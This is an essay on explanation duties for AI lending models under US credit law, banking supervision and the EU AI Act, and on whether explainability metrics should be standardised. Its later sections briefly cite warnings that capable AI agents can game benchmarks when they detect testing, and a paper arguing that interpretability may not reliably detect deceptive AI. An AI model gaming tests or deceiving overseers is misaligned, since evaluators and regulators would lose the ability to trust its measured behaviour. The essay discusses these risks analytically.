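The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main US regulator for consumer lending, addressed AI in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex to understand. It also noted that post-hoc explanations are approximations, that lenders must be able to validate them, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. In 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest item on its sample form when that item doesn't reflect the real reason. Neither circular described how to validate an explanation.

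Such guidance has never been binding, and it has become harder to rely on. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, as part of a general retreat from regulating through guidance. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B rather than the circulars. Applicants, as well as the regulator, can enforce the statute by suing.

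### What financial supervisors have added

Banking supervisors also care about explanations because a bank that doesn't understand its own model may lend to the wrong people and lose money, whether or not any applicant complains. Supervisors' main tool is *model risk management*, a set of expectations about how banks develop, document, check and monitor their models.

*Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, examines how well this tool suits AI. Existing guidance seldom mentions explainability outright, but banks face the requirement indirectly because a model that nobody can explain is hard to validate or document. The paper notes that post-hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that supervisors could sometimes accept a less explainable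 model that performs better, if the bank manages the risk with other safeguards, such as closer monitoring and human oversight. When a model determines how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict where the bank uses it or limit how far its results can lower that amount.

A supervisor can accept less explainability when other safeguards are in place, because it mostly wants the bank to remain sound. Monitoring can show whether a model's estimates of default are still accurate, and limits on the model's use can contain the damage if they aren't. But these safeguards don't tell a refused applicant why they were refused, and Regulation B requires the lender to give those reasons even if it monitors the model well.

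Other supervisors have taken similar positions. In July 2025 the European Central Bank added a section on machine learning to its guide to banks' internal models. It expects these models to be adequately explainable, and complex only where their performance justifies it. Canada's banking supervisor finalised a guideline on model risk in September 2025 that covers AI and takes effect in May 2027. Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. These documents give banks more to do and to write down, and how much more depends on how risky the model is. The bank, and then its supervisor, must still judge whether a model is "adequately explainable".

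### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who receives the explanation | What it must contain | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | Instructions, and enough transparency to interpret outputs | The provider first, then market authorities |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who oversee the system | Whatever they need to interpret outputs correctly and intervene | The provider first, then market authorities |
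| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person, on request | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The deployer first, then authorities or courts |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | The person, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied, in intelligible form | Data protection authorities and courts |
| US credit law | The refused applicant | Specific principal reasons, from factors actually used | Regulators and courts |
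| Banking supervision | The bank's own staff and its supervisor | Enough for the bank to validate and control the model | The supervisor |

One explanation will rarely meet the requirements in every row. A sentence about missed payments could satisfy Regulation B but give a supervisor almost no information about the model. A 200-page validation report might satisfy the supervisor but would be unlikely to meet the Court of Justice's requirement that an explanation be concise.

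### Who decides in practice

The bank initially chooses the attribution method, the baseline and the number of reasons to give, and it can defend a wide range of choices under any of these laws. That freedom is partly deliberate, since the Commission asked for standards that offer providers a range of technical options, and a photograph classifier needs different treatment from a scorecard. It also lets a bank try several respectable methods and send the reasons it finds least embarrassing. If one method ranks income first and another ranks the applicant's neighbourhood first, the bank has an obvious motive to choose the method that ranks income first.

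Regulators and courts can correct this only one case at a time. A judge can rule that a particular letter was too vague, or that it named a factor the model never used. These rulings accumulate as examples, and C-203/22 has already ruled out giving just a formula or an exhaustive list of steps. They are less useful for predicting whether a court would accept SHAP with one baseline but not with another. Courts in Vienna and Madrid could decide that question differently while both applying C-203/22 correctly, and the bank may have replaced the model before either court decides.

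Most explanations never reach a judge, so authorities rely heavily on documents. A supervisor who visits the bank can check that someone named the explanation method, tested it, approved it and trained the loan officers. These records are useful because a bank that must write down its baseline has to notice that it chose one, and a later investigator has somewhere to start. But the file may be complete even if the method regularly produces the wrong reasons, and without an agreed measure, the supervisor may have nothing else to inspect.

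An assessor can still check some claims, such as whether a named factor is an input to the model, or whether the applicant would have qualified without the missed payments. Both checks require the model as it stood on the day of the refusal, so the most useful record in the bank's file may be a saved copy of the model and the figures it used for that applicant.

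## Should standards wait, and what can be standardised now?

A general pass mark for the quality of explanations should wait, because nobody can yet show that the available scores measure the right thing. Narrower requirements could be standardised now. For example, a committee could require a lender to state exactly which question its reasons answer, and an assessor could check those reasons against a saved copy of the model.

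### The case for waiting

Companies adopt most standards by choice, so a standard has to be useful to them. NIST argues that a standard is more likely to be useful, and to be adopted in other countries, if it is based on established science and practical experience. A standard written before the science is established may be "technically incoherent".

There is a real danger that a committee will adopt requirements that conflict. Suppose some members want the features' contributions to add up to the difference between the applicant's estimate and a typical one, while others want applicants to be able to tell from those contributions whether paying off a little debt would help. The committee might approve both because each sounds reasonable, but the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that methods such as SHAP, which satisfy the first requirement, can't guarantee the second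 for complex models.

A standard could also do harm. A medical committee might require AI systems to list five possible diagnoses, hoping to keep doctors open-minded. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, such lists misled radiologists far more often than a single diagnosis did.

NIST treats its verdict on explanation techniques as provisional and expects the standards community to reassess which topics are ready for standardisation. It also wants research on whether standards work, since most existing studies cover only particular examples. One of these studies estimated that a NIST encryption standard was worth $250 billion to the economy over 20 years. There is no comparable estimate for explainability, so the economic cost of waiting is unknown.

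### What testing and transparency can replace

Testing often gives better evidence of reliability than the other substitute NIST suggests for explanation techniques. If the bank lends to 1,000 people whose estimated default risk is about 10%, and about 100 of them default, its supervisor has good evidence that those estimates are sound, even without knowing how the network produced them. Testing estimates above the 15% limit is harder because the bank normally refuses those applicants, but it could lend to a small random sample of them.

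A person can't learn from an average whether the bank treated them correctly. The model might be right about 95% of applicants and wrong about an applicant whose file contains somebody else's missed payments. *Metrics, Explainability and the European AI Act Proposal* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2022) calls the information required by EU privacy law "right-enabling", because people need it to give their view of a decision and to contest it.

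Transparency can do part of that job. If the bank sent the applicant the four figures it had used, the applicant could spot the missed payments that weren't theirs without anyone running SHAP. With 400 figures, somebody would have to pick out the ones that mattered, so the bank would need an explanation method again. A list of figures also does little for an applicant who did miss two payments while in hospital. That person needs to know that the missed payments decided the matter before they can argue that the bank should disregard them.

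Testing a model and explaining its decisions overlap. Suppose a model refuses a loan application, then approves it when an engineer runs it again without the applicant's missed payments. This result is both a test of the model and a reason for the refusal. But it shows only the effect of removing the missed payments, so a standard built on such tests would have to specify which changes to test.

### The case against waiting

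Sovrano and colleagues argue that without standardised metrics, manufacturers will have room for discretion and possibly abuse, which could make the AI Act ineffective and threaten people's rights. With metrics, standards bodies could compare systems and set a required level of explainability. Authorities could check whether a product met that level, and judges could use the same measurements when deciding a case.

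They were writing about the 2021 proposal, which gave affected people no explicit right to an explanation. The final Act added that right but no metric, so their worry about discretion still applies.

The remedy is harder to accept, because the metrics they want don't exist. They ask for metrics that:

- show whether an explanation helps people assess risks to their rights;
- work with every kind of AI system the law covers;
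- adapt to the needs of different audiences;
- are understandable and affordable.

None of the metrics reviewed met all four requirements. Those that rely on human participants do well on the first three, but they are expensive, which could put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. They may also give different results when repeated.

Their review also excludes metrics designed to measure truthfulness, which it treats as separate from explainability. The bank's second letter, which wrongly gave the size of the loan as the reason, might therefore score well on the remaining metrics.

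A poor metric could also leave people worse off than no metric. At present, a bank that sends a misleading explanation has to defend it on its merits. If a harmonised standard contained a weak test, a bank that passed would get a certificate and start with a legal presumption in its favour on the duties the standard covered, while keeping much of its current discretion.

### When the score becomes the goal

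Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target. This can happen even when the bank acts in good faith. Suppose it tries ten explanation tools, each with a true score of 0.65 on an official test with a pass mark of 0.70. The sample of cases moves each result up or down with a standard deviation of 0.05, so each tool has a 16% chance of passing by luck. If the ten results are independent, the chance that at least one tool passes is about 82%, and the bank can then buy that one.

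The problem gets worse when the system under test can adapt. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university research teams, warns that capable AI agents can game today's static benchmarks if they learn they are being tested.

A standard could limit this by making the bank name its tool before testing and by using fresh cases for the final assessment. It could also require the bank to publish its score without setting a pass mark. Companies would still want a good score, but the difference between scoring just below 0.70 and just above it would matter less.

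Another option is to try out a metric in a document with less legal weight. Sovrano and colleagues report that in 2020 CEN and CENELEC proposed developing research-based metrics for explainability and putting them into "pre-standards" such as workshop agreements. An ISO/IEC technical report from the same year discussed measuring the continuity, consistency and selectivity of explanations. Laboratories could use documents like these to check whether they get the same results from a metric before any bank's legal position depends on it.

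### Process duties and assurance cases

Bisconti and Galisai take a middle course. They want general AI standards to set process duties and describe the evidence a provider must collect, but would leave thresholds to each sector. A provider would first declare what its system is for and how it could cause harm, then link each hazard to a control and each control to a test.

The result would be an *assurance case*, a structured argument that connects claims to evidence and states the remaining risk. For the bank, one claim might be that its refusal letters name only factors that affected the model's estimate. The evidence could be a list of the model's inputs and the results of several hundred reruns. The remaining risk might be that income and debt are related, so a rerun that changes only one of them can describe an applicant who is unlikely to exist. An assessor who disagreed could challenge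 a particular step in the argument without having to judge the bank's "explainability" as a whole.

Some of their other suggestions would help with explanations too. Providers would list the functions and interactions they hadn't tested, with a schedule for testing them. They would also supply software that lets outsiders rerun the tests, and would update the assurance case whenever they retrained the model. Where nobody knows the right threshold, a standard could require a gradual release, with monitoring for early signs of harm. The bank might use a new type of letter for 5% of refusals and see whether complaints and successful challenges change before using it for all refusals.

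The weakness is that an orderly argument can rest on bad evidence. If the bank's only evidence were a high deletion score, placing it under a claim wouldn't make it more meaningful. Bisconti and Galisai accept that templates for assurance cases will need time and repeated trials across many products. Their proposal also deals mainly with showing that a system is safe when nobody can explain it fully. That helps a supervisor, but the refused applicant still needs a standard that covers the reasons for a decision.

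### A clause for the lender

Agreement on terms would make such a clause easier to write. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, argue that common definitions would support certification and auditing. They define an explanation as information that contributes to a representative of a target group understanding something, in a given context and with a given goal. Their definition allows the system that explains to be separate from the system it explains, as SHAP is from the bank's network. "Contributes to understanding" is a weak requirement, and Leue and colleagues propose adding correctness to the definition. But the definition does require the drafter to say who the explanation is for and what it should achieve.

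The clause below is only an illustration, and no standards body has written or approved it. It uses the question suggested earlier for refused applicants: what is the smallest set of features that would reverse the refusal?

| Part | What the lender shall do | What this bank might enter |
|---|---|---|
| Question | State the question that the reasons answer | Which smallest group of features, reset to the listed values, would have brought the estimate below 15%? |
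| Audience | State who receives the reasons and what for | Refused applicants deciding whether to check their file, challenge the refusal or apply again |
| Method | Name the procedure, and save the model and the applicant's figures | Try all 15 groups of the four features, and report every group of the smallest size that works |
| Baseline | Publish the reset values before using them | No missed payments, $2,000 of debt, and the typical income and time in job |
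| Stability check | Repeat the method on 200 random refusals with a second published list, and report how often the reasons change | The same list, but with one missed payment |
| Known failures | List the situations in which the reasons could mislead | Errors in the file, unrealistic combinations of values, and reasons that change with the list |

If the contributions add up, resetting the applicant's two missed payments lowers the estimate from 22% to 13%, which is enough for approval. Resetting debt alone gives 17%. Income was already typical, so resetting it changes nothing, and resetting the applicant's long time in the same job raises the estimate to 24%. The letter would therefore list only missed payments.

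On the second list, the applicant still has one missed payment. If each missed payment adds 4.5 points, removing one gives 17.5%, and the model still refuses. Resetting debt as well gives 12.5%. The smallest group of changes that reverses the refusal is now missed payments and debt together, so the bank would have to count this applicant among those whose reasons changed. It could also put both results in the letter, which would be more useful to the applicant than a list of percentage points: "With no missed payments, you would have been approved. With one, you would also have needed less debt."

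An assessor could repeat all of this with about 6,000 runs of the saved model, which would take little time for a model with four inputs. A second assessor with the same files should get the same answers. If the reasons changed for 30 of the 200 applicants, the bank would report a rate of 15%, plus or minus about five percentage points. The clause sets no pass mark for this rate, because nobody knows how much instability applicants can tolerate.

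The method needs some changes for larger models. A model with 30 features has more than a billion possible groups of features, but only 4,525 contain three features or fewer. A lender could search those and say so when none of them worked. A lender that took Rudin's advice and used a scorecard could do the calculations the clause requires by hand. The method wouldn't suit a model that reads free text, because such a model has no short list of features to reset.

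A bank that met this clause would have shown that the stated changes reverse the refusal in its saved model, but not that the estimate was accurate or fair, or that the missed payments in the file belonged to the applicant. The check doesn't show how the network combines its inputs or whether applicants understand the letter. Meeting the clause also wouldn't guarantee that the bank had met its current legal duties, since the methods in the US commentary rank factors differently.

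The published values would also remain open to dispute. If a bank wrote its own list, it might choose values that kept an awkward feature, such as the applicant's neighbourhood, out of its letters, so a banking committee with consumer representatives should set the list. The entry on known failures could follow the XAI Evaluation Cards, which already include a description of a metric's weaknesses.

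### Funding the research first

Governments can also try to improve the science before they ask for standards, as the White House partly did in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Breaking Defense reports that the plan says technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan called for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA with the US National Science Foundation and a centre at NIST. LawAI, a legal research group, thought all three of the plan's actions on interpretability were likely to be useful for the security of advanced AI.

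The Federation of American Scientists has argued for several steps relevant to standards, including common benchmarks and user-centred research. It also wants the federal government to prioritise interpretable AI when buying systems for high-stakes uses. A buyer can do this without waiting for a standards committee, because it can write its own requirements into a contract.

The programme that followed is called AI Forge. Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on its research problems in January 2026. One of the five problems under interpretability is to move from findings such as "this feature mattered" to testable claims about what causes a model's decisions. Another is to generate explanations automatically, and here DARPA warns of "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much.

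The programme's results are some way off. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. Projects last 12 months, so even the first ones are unlikely to finish much before December 2027, when the EU's duties for credit models begin. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists the research problems for the second round, including a new group on AI assurance. One of these problems is how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change, which is close to the purpose of an assurance case.

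AI Forge may not fill the gap in evidence that worried NIST. DARPA wants benchmarks that reflect real missions and explanations suited to different users, but those users are mostly military operators and the people who audit their systems. Studies of ordinary applicants would be fairly cheap. Paying $20 each to the 3,800 people needed to detect the small average benefit in Haag's review would cost $76,000, about a twentieth of the $1.5 million limit for a first-round AI Forge project.

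Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for more research in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI models, and wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He described this as a race because very powerful AI might arrive at about the same time. He also noted that a legal duty to explain mortgage decisions can prevent lenders from using opaque models. But he opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He instead recommended a process duty, under which companies would disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

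Some researchers doubt that interpretability methods will ever be reliable enough. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that interpretability can be one useful layer of protection among several, but probably won't provide high confidence that a very capable model is not deceiving people. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), arguing that large networks may be too complex to reduce to a mechanism that people can follow. They would rather study the broad patterns in a network's activity.

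The teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both since shifted towards narrower problems, which supports the critics' doubts about complete explanations of a network. It remains unclear whether a partial scan could catch most serious faults, which is closer to what Amodei hoped for. Researchers could test this by planting faults in a network and checking whether a scan finds them, without having to explain the whole network.

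Whichever side of this argument is right, a bank could meet the lender's clause now with a saved model, a published list of values and a few thousand reruns. If the critics are right that a full account of large networks may never come, a committee that waits for one before writing any requirement about reasons could wait indefinitely.
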